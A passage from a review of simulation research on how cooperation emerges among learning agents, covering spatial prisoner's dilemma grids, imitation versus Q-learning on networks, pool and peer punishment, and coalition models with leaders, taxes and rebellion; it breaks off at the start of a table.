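Exploration can even help cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions also change their environment, and widespread defection ruins it. The agents learned how often to take each action and received a bonus for keeping their behaviour somewhat random. With a moderate bonus, mutual defection was no longer a stable outcome, and if the agents cared enough about the future, learning could lead to cooperation from any starting point. The randomness kept agents from defecting too consistently, so the environment stayed prosperous and cooperation became more valuable.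 This game resembles a commons more closely than the standard prisoner's dilemma does, but the result comes from equations in which agents evaluate their actions much faster than they change their behaviour. It does not show that exploration helps Q-learners in a game whose payoffs never change.

Constant exploration only partly answers the objection. The agents in Banchio and Mantegazza's model explore forever and still cooperate only because their estimates are wrong. A stricter test would freeze one agent's strategy and let the other learn an exact best reply to it. The best reply to a memoryless agent is always to defect, so the cooperation that Waltman and Kaymak found fails this test, as does spontaneous coupling. The best reply to a Pavlov player is Pavlov itself if γ is high enough, so the cooperation in Bertrand and colleagues' proof passes, even though their agents never explored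 in the simplest case.

The test takes the learning rule as given. Meylahn and Schäfer note that cooperation between pricing algorithms would amount to collusion only if firms had an incentive to adopt such algorithms. Any selfish agent that can choose how it learns would likewise need an incentive to adopt a rule that leads to cooperation. If its partner uses a rule that leads to Pavlov, the agent might earn more with a rule like M-FOS, and a proof about two identical Q-learners cannot rule that out.

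## Simulated populations that learn by imitation

Imitators copy whoever did well instead of learning from their own payoffs as Q-learners do. Researchers usually study imitation in large simulated populations whose members each keep one strategy until they copy another. If everyone can meet and copy everyone else, imitation destroys cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same population. Cooperation can survive when agents have fixed neighbours or can stay out of the game, even without a coalition or a ruler.

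### Clusters on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model whose players have no memory and only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect. Each player occupies one square of a grid and plays the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *b* from a cooperator, with *b* above 1, and all other payoffs are 0. All players then simultaneously adopt the strategy of the player with the highest total payoff in their neighbourhood, themselves included.

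These payoffs make the dilemma milder than usual. Since P and S are both 0, a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating, so the only incentive to defect is greed, the chance to earn more by exploiting a cooperator. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, reports that making S slightly negative does not change the overall behaviour.

A block of nine cooperators among defectors shows how a cluster survives. The cooperators' payoffs are in bold:

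| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 2*b* | 3*b* | 2*b* | *b* |
| 2*b* | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2*b* |
| 3*b* | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3*b* |
| 2*b* | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2*b* |
| *b* | 2*b* | 3*b* | 2*b* | *b* |

A lone cooperator would earn 0 and disappear in one step. In the block, every outer cooperator touches the centre, which earns 8, so it keeps cooperating unless a nearby defector earns more than 8.

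Suppose *b* is 1.6. The defectors opposite the middle of each side earn the most of any defector, 4.8. The cooperator facing each of them earns 5, so all three defectors along each side switch to cooperation. The defector diagonally outside each corner touches only one cooperator, which earns 3, while the defectors next to that corner defector earn 3.2, so it keeps defecting. The block therefore grows from 9 cooperators to 21.

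If *b* is 1.7, the best-placed defectors earn 5.1. No defector switches, and the block stays as it is. The eight outer cooperators switch to defection only when 3*b* exceeds 8, which requires *b* to be above 2.67. The centre follows one step later.

Defectors do better at the corners of a square block of defectors, where each one touches five cooperators and earns 5*b*. That is more than any cooperator can earn once *b* exceeds 8/5. Nowak (2006) combines the two thresholds in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of *Evolutionary Dynamics*. When *b* is below 8/5, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing, and when it is above 5/3, only clusters of defectors can. Between those values, cooperators advance along straight borders and retreat at corners. The pattern keeps changing, but from most starting points the share of cooperators stays close to 30%.

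That result holds only when *b* is between 1.6 and about 1.67, or between 1.8 and 2 if players also play against themselves, as in Nowak and May's simulations. Outside the relevant range, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting pattern. Cooperators usually hold most of the grid when *b* is lower and survive in a few static clusters when it is somewhat higher.

Cooperation survives here partly because imitators misjudge their own interests by crediting a strategy with payoffs that were due to a location. The defector that switches at *b* = 1.6 was earning 4.8 and would earn only 3 if it switched alone. It switches because a neighbour in a better location earned 5. The cooperator at the centre of the block could earn 12.8 by defecting, but it never discovers this because everyone it can observe cooperates.

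### Changing the order, the noise and the network

The straight borders that favour cooperators stay straight only if everyone switches at once. Suppose one defector on a long straight border switches to cooperation before the others, with *b* still at 1.6. It earns 3, while the defectors on either side now touch four cooperators each and earn 6.4. The border is now irregular, which favours defectors.

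Many later models therefore pick one player at a time and compare it with one random neighbour. If the player earned *U* and the neighbour earned *U′*, the player copies the neighbour with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[(U-U')/K\right]}$$

where *K* is the amount of noise. With *K* = 0.4, a player copies a neighbour that earned 1 more than it did 92% of the time, and one that earned 1 less 8% of the time.

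The change makes cooperation far more fragile. On a grid with four neighbours per player, Nowak found that clusters of cooperators can expand for *b* up to 2 when everyone copies the best neighbour simultaneously. With random order and *K* = 0.4, cooperators die out once *b* exceeds about 1.07, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. At *b* = 1.03, they survive only if *K* is between about 0.08 and 1.15, so they disappear both when players copy almost at random (high *K*) and when they almost never make a mistake (low *K*). Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared spatial with fully mixed populations and likewise found that space helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only in a "small but important parameter range".

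The shape of the network affects cooperation as much as the copying rule does. In a line, where each player has two neighbours, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 and the defector earns at least *b*, so cooperation always dies out. In networks made of triangles that share corners, three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each while an adjacent defector earns only *b*, so cooperation can survive even with almost no noise.

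Imitators cooperate most on networks with a few highly connected players, or hubs. A hub that defects earns a lot at first, but as its neighbours copy it, it runs out of cooperators to exploit. When neighbours copy a cooperating hub, its earnings rise until they exceed those of the defecting hub, which may then start cooperating too. But this advantage depends on adding up payoffs over many neighbours. When researchers divided each player's total by its number of neighbours, most of the gain in cooperation disappeared.

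Results also depend on how widely players compare themselves with others, even when they are choosing among language models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that imitation would favour the model that contributed least if the population was a single six-player group. In a larger mixed population, they calculated that it would favour a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk of a shared loss was moderate or high.

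A coalition model whose agents copy their neighbours therefore needs a comparison run on the same network and with the same copying rule, but without the coalition.

### Individual learners on a network

Imitation also requires agents to know what others earn. A fishing crew can see a neighbour's nets but usually not their accounts. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's strategic choices, and separate experiments in which people responded to what others did rather than what they earned.

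Agents that learn from their own payoffs don't need this information, but a cluster of cooperators is no longer protected by its members' ignorance of what defection pays. A learner at the centre will sooner or later try defecting and find that it pays. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* describes the imitation rules in earlier network studies as "designed to favour cooperation". Its learning agents could also choose their own neighbours, and they reached full cooperation.

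*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tested individual learners on fixed networks. Each of 32 agents had its own small neural network, trained by Q-learning, and played random neighbours for 100,000 rounds. Before each game, an agent saw only its opponent's previous move. Agents acted at random 5% of the time and had a discount factor of 0.99. The payoffs were T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3. These are relatively favourable to cooperation, because defecting on a cooperator adds only 0.1, while mutual cooperation yields 0.4 more than mutual defection.

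Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three types and measured how often both players defected in the last 100 rounds:

- **Random networks.** Each pair of agents had the same chance of a link. Above a chance of 0.2, which gives about six neighbours each, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.
- **Small-world networks.** Agents began with four links each to nearby agents, and the program then rewired some links at random. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average shortest path between two agents was longer than 3.5 steps, and exceeded 90% when it was shorter than 3.
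- **Networks with hubs.** Mutual defection never rose above 60% when the average path was longer than 3 steps. In many of the networks with paths shorter than 2.5, it exceeded 80%.

Son and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of strategy several times in a row, so steady cooperation with players who retaliate is rewarded less reliably, much as if the agent cared less about the future. The second is that short paths let defection spread through the population sooner. The small-world networks support the second because the average number of neighbours stays constant. But rewiring also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so these runs cannot separate the effect of shorter paths from that of weaker clustering.

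On networks with hubs, more links increased cooperation among imitators but defection among these learners. The learning rule may not be the only reason, because the imitators collected payoffs from all their neighbours at once, while the learners played one opponent at a time.

Individual learning does not always do worse than imitation. Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods game on a grid in which Q-learners cooperated at a substantially lower multiplier than imitators did. Those learners could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) lists added noise, different learning algorithms and knowledge of neighbours' payoffs among the mechanisms by which agents with fixed positions have learned to cooperate.

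### Choosing whom to play and whom to help

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let each agent choose its partner from the whole population. They ran each setting 20 times for 200,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation became common whether agents saw one, five or ten of the other player's past moves. But when agents saw one past move and the other player's identity, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

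Being able to identify partners helped defectors more than cooperators. A defector that nobody chooses only has to learn how to exploit the one partner it picks, while a popular cooperator meets many agents and has to learn separately which of them to punish. When agents could see five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

Even without identities, a longer record slowed the spread of cooperation because it let defectors seek out unconditional cooperators. A player who always cooperates and one who retaliates can look the same after a single move, so a defector cannot reliably pick its victims. Over five or ten moves, the retaliator's record is likely to include some defections.

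Imitators can use simpler signals to direct help. In image scoring, which Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, each agent has a public score that rises when it helps someone and falls when it refuses. Agents help those with good scores, so help from strangers can make up for what a helpful agent gives away. But refusing to help a known defector also lowers an agent's score, so an agent that discriminates between good and bad recipients can receive less help later.

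A tag is a visible marker that has no effect on payoffs. In a 2001 model by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, agents helped others whose tags were close enough to their own, and successful agents passed on both their tag and their tolerance. Groups of similar agents helped one another without remembering anything. But agents with identical tags had to help each other. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt showed in 2002 that cooperation broke down when such agents could refuse, because a defector could share a tag with others and give them nothing.

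### Paying for punishment

Punishment can protect cooperation without clusters or reputations, but it lowers the punisher's own payoff. Second-order free riders contribute to the common project but leave punishing defectors to others, so they keep more than the punishers do. Imitators should therefore copy them until nobody punishes and defectors can return.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, modelled this problem with a public goods game that players could decline to join. The program repeatedly draws groups of five from a population of 100. A contribution costs 1, and the program triples it and divides it among the other participants, so contributors get nothing back from their own contribution. If all contribute, each ends with 2. If all free-ride, each gets 0. There are five strategies:

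- **Contributors** contribute but do not punish.
- **Defectors** join the game and contribute nothing.
- **Abstainers** stay out and earn 1 whatever the others do.
- **Peer-punishers** contribute, then pay 0.7 to fine each defector in their group 0.7.
- **Pool-punishers** contribute and also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund before the game. Each of them adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender.

Players update their strategies by comparing their earnings with those of a randomly chosen member of the population. The more the other player earns relative to them, the more likely they are to copy that player's strategy, as in the noisy grid models. In the limit that Sigmund and colleagues call strong imitation, they always copy a higher earner and never a lower one. Occasionally a player explores by switching to a random strategy instead.

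If exploration is very rare, almost everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, and a newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Without punishment, the population cycles between strategies. Defectors exploit contributors and replace them. Once everyone defects, defectors earn 0 and an abstainer earns 1, so abstainers take over. A lone contributor among abstainers has nobody to play with and also earns 1, but chance copying may produce a second one. The two can then earn 2 each by working together, and cooperation spreads again.

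The formulas that Sigmund and colleagues derived give the following percentages of time that a population of 100 spends under each strategy. Under second-order punishment, punishers also fine those who contribute but do not help punish.

| Punishment available | Contributors | Defectors | Abstainers | Pool-punishers | Peer-punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| Pool, without second-order | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | – |
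| Pool, with second-order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Peer, with or without second-order | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 94 |
| Both, without second-order | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Both, with second-order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Pool punishment fails on its own because pool-punishers must always pay the fee. When everyone is a pool-punisher, each earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. A newcomer who contributes but skips the fee earns 2, so others copy it and the fund disappears. With second-order punishment, four pool-punishers fine this newcomer 2.8, which leaves it with −0.8. A newcomer who contributes nothing receives 3 from the common project and pays the same fine, which leaves 0.2. Both newcomers earn less than 1.3, so neither can spread.

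Punishing lowers peer-punishers' payoffs only when somebody defects. When nobody does, they earn 2, the same as contributors who never punish, so which of the two gets copied is random. Non-punishing contributors will occasionally take over by luck, which allows defectors to return, but a single newcomer has only a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Second-order punishment hardly helps peer-punishers because they cannot recognise a second-order free rider until there is a defector to punish. Pool-punishers can do so immediately because the fee is due before the game.

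Pool punishment is stable, but it lowers the population's income by about a third. A population of pool-punishers earns 1.3 per player. When both types of punishment are available and nobody fines second-order free riders, the percentages in the table give an average income of about 1.95, even including the periods when cooperation collapses. Imitators adopt the poorer arrangement because each compares its payoff with those of others in the current population, not with what everyone would earn under a different system.

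Which punishment system looks better depends partly on how often agents switch strategies at random, and more switching favors pool punishment. In simulations without second-order punishment, cooperation collapsed and abstainers took over once about one update in a hundred was a random switch. Pool-punishers who also fined second-order free riders withstood much higher rates.

Starting from universal defection, punishment can become established only if players are able to abstain. A lone punisher among defectors gives up payoff to contribute and punish and gets nothing in return, so nobody copies it. When players can abstain, abstainers can replace the defectors, and a few punishers can then establish themselves among the abstainers, since even pool-punishers earn 1.3 together instead of 1. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that needing an option to abstain limits where the model applies.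 Herders with no other way to make a living cannot leave the pasture, and the model has no stock of grass that overuse could deplete.

The players learn whether to support the punishment fund, but the program ensures that the fund identifies every offender and collects every fine. If each fee funded a fine of only 0.4, a lone defector would pay 1.6 and keep 1.4, more than the pool-punishers earn, and defection could spread. The model also doesn't allow anyone to punish contributors out of spite or steal from the fund. Sigmund and colleagues leave open "who guards the guardians" and how players would set up such a fund.

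## Simulated coalitions with leaders and taxes

A punishment fund can keep defectors in check, but someone has to run it and collect the money. In simulations of coalitions with leaders, some agents in the population take on this role. They attract followers, tell them how to play and charge them for membership. Most of these simulations force followers to cooperate with one another, which limits what the results can prove about selfish learners.

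### Tribute, threats and commitment

Axelrod (1995), in *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors*, simulated how an authority could arise among actors that start out roughly equal. Ten actors, representing small states, sit in a circle. Each starts with wealth between 300 and 500 and gains 20 from each year's harvest. Three times a year, the program picks an actor at random, and that actor may demand tribute from a neighbour. The neighbour can either fight or hand over 250, or all it has if that is less. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. If an actor with 400 fights one with 300, they end with 325 and 200, so the gap between them widens.

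The actor making the demand looks for a neighbour that is weaker than itself but rich enough to be worth targeting. The target fights if fighting would cost it less than paying. At the start, targets always fight, because even an actor with 500 can do only 125 of damage. No one pays tribute until fights have nearly ruined some actors, or until others own more than 1,000 and can do over 250 of damage.

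Alliances form through mutual commitments between pairs of actors, which range from 0 to 100%. A pair's commitment rises by 10 points when one pays tribute to the other or when both fight on the same side, and falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. When a fight breaks out, neighbouring actors side with whichever party they are more committed to and contribute that percentage of their wealth. In one run, actor 5 fought its neighbour, actor 4, and extracted tribute from it a year later. With actor 4's support, it could then reach actor 3, which also paid tribute. Three years later, actors 3 and 4 both helped it fight actor 2.

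Over 1,000 simulated years, the actors usually formed clusters whose members had commitments of at least 50% to one another. Members of a cluster acted together against outsiders, and none ever fought the cluster's strongest member. In one of five runs, however, protecting small allies drew the strongest actor into a series of wars around year 900 that destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth.

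Axelrod presented the emergence of such authorities as a major way out of the tragedy of the commons, since an authority can regulate what its members take. But the model contains no shared resource and no prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod describes it as "based upon extortion rather than cooperation". Tribute only moves wealth around, and fights destroy it. Without any demands for tribute, harvests alone would have left every actor with more than 20,000 after 1,000 years. In the five runs, 36 of the 50 actors finished with 10,000 or less, which is under half that amount.

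Axelrod claims only that his model is an existence proof, showing that simple local rules can generate a higher level of organisation. Eckhart Arnold contrasts simulations of the evolution of cooperation with Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, whose core mechanism researchers can trace empirically. The models that followed Axelrod's, which add leaders and tribute to the prisoner's dilemma, also need a mechanism that researchers can trace empirically.

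### Leaders on a grid

Juan Burguillo-Rial of the University of Vigo published the first of these models in 2009. It has 1,600 agents, one in each cell of a 40 by 40 grid, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. An agent has one of three roles:

- **Independent agents** choose their own moves. Some imitate, by copying with some probability the move that most of their neighbours made in the previous round. Others learn individually, by raising the probability of whichever move has paid better.
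- **Members** play as their leader orders and pay the leader a share of their earnings as a tax.
- **Leaders** set the tax. Every leader gives the same orders, which are to cooperate with fellow members and defect on everyone else.

*Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks* (Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2011) sets out rules for joining and leaving coalitions. An independent agent with the worst payoff in its neighbourhood joins the coalition of the neighbour with the highest payoff, or starts one with that neighbour. An agent with an average payoff does the same only if it already has some commitment to that neighbour, a concept taken from Axelrod. Members with high payoffs become more committed to their leader. A member with the lowest payoff in its neighbourhood switches to the coalition of the neighbour with the highest, and one with little commitment may become independent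 if an independent neighbour has the highest payoff. Agents also undergo random changes with a probability of 5%, which can alter an independent agent's move or a leader's tax, or make a member leave.

Burguillo-Rial also added a penalty for agents that meet a defecting member of another coalition. The penalty equals the natural logarithm of that coalition's size, so it is 2.3 against a coalition of ten and 4.6 against a coalition of 100, which is more than the payoff of 3 from a round of mutual cooperation. According to Weerakoon, agents that had cooperated also suffered the penalty, which helped drive them into a coalition that included everyone. Joining is therefore partly a way to escape a threat, as paying tribute was in Axelrod's model.

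A population gains little from coalitions while they are small, because members defect on outsiders. In a simplified example, square coalitions fill the whole grid, each agent has four neighbours, and the payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no tax or penalty. Agents then earn 3 from each fellow member and 1 from each outsider.

| Size of each coalition | Games against outsiders | Average payoff per game |
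|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 by 4 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| Whole grid | none | 3.0 |

Agents that chose every move by tossing a coin would average 2.25, which is more than agents average in a grid full of four-member coalitions. The penalty widens the gap. The number of agents that have joined a coalition is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, because members of small coalitions often defect against members of other coalitions.

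Salazar and colleagues report that the coalitions on the grid grew until, given enough time, a single one emerged. They also report that its members earned about 99% of the maximum and that taxes fell below 1%.

### Taxes and the right to rebel

Because a grid gives every agent the same number of neighbours and no shortcuts, Salazar and colleagues also ran the same rules on two kinds of network that more closely resemble real ones. In the small-world networks, each agent had about ten links, many of them to agents who shared its neighbours. In the scale-free networks, a few hubs had around 150 links, while most agents had far fewer. Each experiment consisted of 50 simulations in which 1,000 agents played for up to 20,000 steps with the standard payoffs.

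The grid rules did badly on both kinds of network. On the small-world networks, about 60 coalitions coexisted, and leaders took about 44% of their members' earnings. Members kept about 20% of the maximum payoff of 3 per game, less than the 33% (1 per game) they would have received if the whole population had defected. Before tax they earned about 36%, so the leaders took more than the gain from organising.

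A leader can charge so much because leaving alone is a bad option. Consider a member whose neighbours all belong to the same coalition. At a tax rate of *t*, it keeps 3(1 − *t*) per game. If it leaves, its neighbours must defect on it, and the best it can do is defect too and earn 1. Leaving pays only if

$$3(1-t)<1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

A tax of 44% is well below that. A rival leader nearby or a revolt by many members at once can push the tax down.

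Salazar and colleagues traced the fragmentation to the joining rule for agents with average payoffs. In a tightly knit neighbourhood, an agent that left its coalition was still surrounded by former partners to whom it was committed, so the rule made it rejoin. Without that rule, one coalition took over the small-world networks, the tax fell to about 5% and members' payoffs rose to about 90% of the maximum. Nearly any agent on such a network can become a leader, and the leaders competed for members by undercutting one another's taxes.

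Salazar and colleagues also let a dissatisfied leader disband its coalition, which freed many agents at once and helped a single coalition form faster. With these changes, the agents no longer needed commitments, the central mechanism of Axelrod's model.

Their last addition lets members resist high taxes. Each agent now has two numbers, the highest tax it will accept and the probability that it rebels by leaving if the leader charges more. Agents regularly send their numbers and their payoff to others, and the receiver adopts the numbers of the highest earner it has heard from. Through this social learning, agents copy attitudes to taxes instead of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma.

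| Rules | Small-world networks | Scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid rules | About 60 coalitions; tax 44%; members' payoff 20% of maximum | One coalition, with 18% of agents outside it; tax 44%; members' payoff 50% |
| Simplified joining and leaving | One coalition; tax 5%; members' payoff 90% | One coalition, with about a third outside it; tax 44% |
| Tax limits and rebellion added | One coalition; tax 2.5%; payoff 93% | One stable coalition; tax 20% |

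On small-world networks, most of the rise from 20% to 93% came from dropping one bad rule rather than from rebellion. Rebellion mattered more for stability. Under the earlier rules, random changes kept removing agents from the coalition. Under the new rules, agents left only when they had a grievance, and about 99.5% of all agents belonged to the single coalition by step 2,000. On scale-free networks, where simplifying the rules had not lowered the tax, the right to rebel cut it by more than half.

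The tax stayed at 20% on scale-free networks because hubs face little competition. An agent with 150 neighbours can recruit far more easily than one with 20, so a hub soon becomes the only leader. For the same reason, a single coalition formed in under 200 steps, compared with about 1,100 on small-world networks.

Rebellion is a kind of public good, because an agent that leaves a large coalition loses income, while everyone who stays benefits if the leader then lowers the tax. On small-world networks, the agents settled on a rebellion probability of about 55%, even though each could have left the rebelling to others, as second-order free riders leave punishing to others. A likely reason is that an agent loses no income by being willing to rebel while the tax stays below its limit, so imitators have no reason to copy agents that are less willing.

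A population with one leader depends on that leader, so Salazar and colleagues tested the effect of removing it at step 4,000. All its members became independent at once, and several small coalitions formed. A single new coalition replaced them in under 100 steps on scale-free networks and under 600 on small-world ones. It formed faster than the first because agents had kept their tax limits and rebellion probabilities. The test covers only a leader that disappears. A leader that stays and abuses its position can do more harm, but the worst a leader can do in this simulation is charge too much tax.

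The low taxes also depend on the tax paying for nothing. The program makes members cooperate at no cost, so the leader keeps the money, and members can cut the tax almost to zero without weakening cooperation. Real authorities have to spend some of it on enforcement. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) extends a public goods model in which a tax covers part of the cost of punishing defectors. Cooperation survives in that model only if the multiplier on contributions is above a critical level, and the extended version can produce cycles in which competing strategies displace one another. In such a model, cutting the tax could bring defection back.

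### Joining fees and learned moves

Weerakoon's coalitions charge a fee once, on entry, so a leader cannot take more from members who have already paid. The fee is a fixed amount minus the natural logarithm of the coalition's size. A coalition of 100 charges 4.6 less than an agent that is just starting one, which makes it easier for large coalitions to grow. Members learn whether to cooperate with outsiders or defect on them, while leaders always defect. If a leader moves to a larger coalition, the highest-earning member takes over, whereas in Salazar and colleagues' model the coalition dissolves.

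Weerakoon kept a version of Burguillo-Rial's penalty but applied it only when both sides defect. With the standard payoffs, an agent that defects against a defecting member of a coalition of *n* gets 1 − ln *n*, and one that cooperates gets 0. Once the coalition has three members, defecting yields about −0.1 or less, so cooperating is the better reply. An outsider is then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The coalition coerces it, and it cooperates for the same reason that Axelrod's weaker actors paid tribute.

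The 2,500 agents played on a 50 by 50 grid and remembered their last ten encounters with each neighbour. Weerakoon compared two learning rules. Under temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps a record of what each action has earned and moves it towards the latest reward multiplied by the share of neighbours who cooperated, so an agent surrounded by defectors discounts what it earns. The other rule is a form of Q-learning that keeps one value per action, without separate values for different situations, so these agents cannot learn to cooperate the way Q-learners with memory do.

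Q-learning did better than temporal-difference learning, and both did better in the long run than the imitation and individual learning rules that Burguillo-Rial had used. Those older rules settled down sooner but then stopped improving. The population's total reward first fell, while independent defectors dominated, and then rose as more agents joined coalitions. With Q-learners, membership depended heavily on how far agents could reach:

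| Neighbourhood radius | Independent cooperators | Independent defectors | Members | Coalitions | Members in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 1,554 | 818 | 24 | 71 |
| 1 (eight neighbours) | 5 | 49 | 2,398 | 48 | 139 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2,459 | 41 | 377 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2,466 | 34 | 228 |

Even at the widest radius, 34 coalitions remained and the largest held less than a tenth of the population. Every agent can therefore belong to a coalition while a good deal of defection continues at the borders, and the membership counts do not measure this defection. The learning rules are also hard to compare, because learning affects both how an agent treats outsiders and which neighbour it rates best, and so which coalition it joins. A better score for Q-learning may mean only that its agents joined a coalition sooner.

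### Cooperation by decree

In all three of these prisoner's dilemma models, the program forces coalition members to cooperate with one another. This removes the dilemma inside the coalition, so a single coalition of everyone guarantees full cooperation no matter what its members have learned. The simulations show that an agent can get a higher payoff by joining such a coalition than by facing it from outside, but they don't show that selfish agents learn to cooperate when they are free to cheat. The same restriction applies to an experiment that pits coalitions against hierarchies.

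A defender of the models can reply that nobody has to join or stay. People often escape dilemmas by signing contracts that they would later be tempted to break, and a selfish agent that gives up the option of cheating so that others will deal with it has solved a real problem. On this reading, the models are about how agents come to accept a binding commitment and how much tax they pay for it. In Salazar and colleagues' simulations, competition brought taxes down where many agents could lead, but taxes stayed high where a hub had no serious rival.

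This reply is right about contracts, but the choice in these models is less free than it suggests. Agents mostly join by a fixed rule, when they have the lowest payoff in their neighbourhood, and in the earlier versions many of them left at random. The coalition also determines how bad it is to stay outside. In Burguillo-Rial's model and that of Salazar and colleagues, members must defect against every outsider, even cooperative ones. In Burguillo-Rial's and Weerakoon's models, members can impose a penalty that grows with their numbers. An agent that joins to avoid this treatment shows that it prefers membership to being a coalition's target. It might not prefer the coalition to a world without one, and on the small-world networks under the grid rules it would not have.

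Outside a simulation, a contract to cooperate also needs enforcement through courts, monitors or the threat of expulsion, all of which take resources and can fail. The natural test is to make the contract less binding and measure how much cooperation remains.

### Loosening the bond

*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) reduces the coalition to a single joint decision. Its agents have positions on a ring. Sometimes an agent revises its move alone and picks the one with the highest payoff. At other times a few agents form a coalition and change their moves together, if none of them loses and at least one gains.

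Suppose each agent plays its two neighbours for the standard payoffs and everyone defects, so each earns 2. If two adjacent agents switch to cooperation together, each gets 3 from the other and 0 from its remaining neighbour. Both gain, so the coalition switches. But if one of them later revises its move alone, it will defect, because that raises its total from 3 to 6. Cooperation therefore depends on how often agents decide jointly. Das Bairagya and colleagues found a threshold, set by the propensity to collaborate and the benefit of cooperation, below which defection dominates and above which cooperation persists.

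This bond is much weaker than a leader's orders, because it involves no leader, tax or lasting membership. It still binds both partners, because neither can back out at the moment of the switch. If one could, it would collect 5 while the other cooperated alone.

Peleteiro, Burguillo and Bazzan (2012), in *How Coalitions Enhance Cooperation in the IPD over Complex Networks*, went further by letting members decide how to behave towards one another. The agents learned that joining a coalition and cooperating inside it brought them higher payoffs. This is the most direct answer to the objection, since the cooperation is no longer programmed in. But these agents play an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which learners can come to cooperate without any coalition, so only the additional cooperation can be attributed to the coalition.

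A larger study measured that difference in a trading game. In *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching*, Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2013) call the assumption that members cooperate "too restrictive", and their coalitions have no leaders. Only some of the 400 agents own a resource. An agent can be a trader, who buys from and sells to other traders, or a possessor, who defects when it owns a resource and cooperates when it does not. The members of each coalition vote on whether to act as traders or possessors towards one another, and on which to be towards outsiders. They base their votes on what has been profitable in the past, and they divide the coalition's earnings equally.

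When fewer than 20% of agents owned a resource, around 75% of coalition members traded with one another, while most refused to trade with outsiders. Once resources were more plentiful, coalitions learned from experience that this refusal was wasteful, and trading with outsiders became the dominant choice too. By contrast, members under leaders in Burguillo-Rial's model and that of Salazar and colleagues must always defect against outsiders.

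Agents could also rewire, dropping a bad neighbour for a better one. Coalitions and rewiring together raised payoffs by up to 30% on small-world networks and up to 25% on scale-free ones, compared with agents who had neither. Agents in the leaderless coalitions also earned more than agents under Salazar and colleagues' leaders, and their advantage grew as resources became more plentiful. The two models differ in several ways, including the tax and who decides the coalition's behaviour, so the comparison does not show why agents under leaders earned less.

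However, equal sharing removes the dilemma in another way. In this game T is 2.5, R is 1.25 and S is 0, so a pair earns 2.5 in total whether one member exploits the other or both cooperate. Since all of it goes into a common pot, the exploiter gains nothing. Members are free to defect on one another but have no reason to, much like members of the reward-sharing teams in some deep reinforcement learning experiments.

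The incentive to cheat returns if some members ignore the agreement. When Peleteiro and colleagues added such free riders to the trading game, the population's gains dropped by 14% to 33%, depending on the number of free riders. Coalitions detected and expelled them, but agents had no identities, so an expelled free rider could join another coalition without being recognized.

### Coalitions that only share information

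In *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring* (2014), Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong model coalitions whose members only report reputations to one another, with no orders, taxes or shared earnings. The 400 agents meet at random in pairs, and one of the two can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other. Reputation is measured by Nowak and Sigmund's image score, which in this model rises by 1 with each gift and falls by 1 with each refusal, within a range of −5 to 5.

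Each agent's strategy is a threshold *k*, and the agent gives only to recipients whose score is at least *k*. Agents with *k* = −5 give to everybody and those with *k* = 6 give to nobody. An agent knows the scores of its neighbours and fellow coalition members, and assumes everyone else's score is 0. Peleteiro and colleagues call a strategy cooperative if *k* is 0 or lower, because an agent using it gives to strangers. After each round, each agent copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff was higher than its own.

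The worst-paid agent in a neighbourhood looks for a coalition with a high average score, and larger coalitions have extra pull. Agents can also rewire by dropping the neighbour with the lowest score and linking to the highest-scoring member of their coalition. They are more likely to do this the worse their neighbours' reputations are. Peleteiro and colleagues tried each mechanism alone and then both together:

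| Mechanism | Small-world networks | Scale-free networks |
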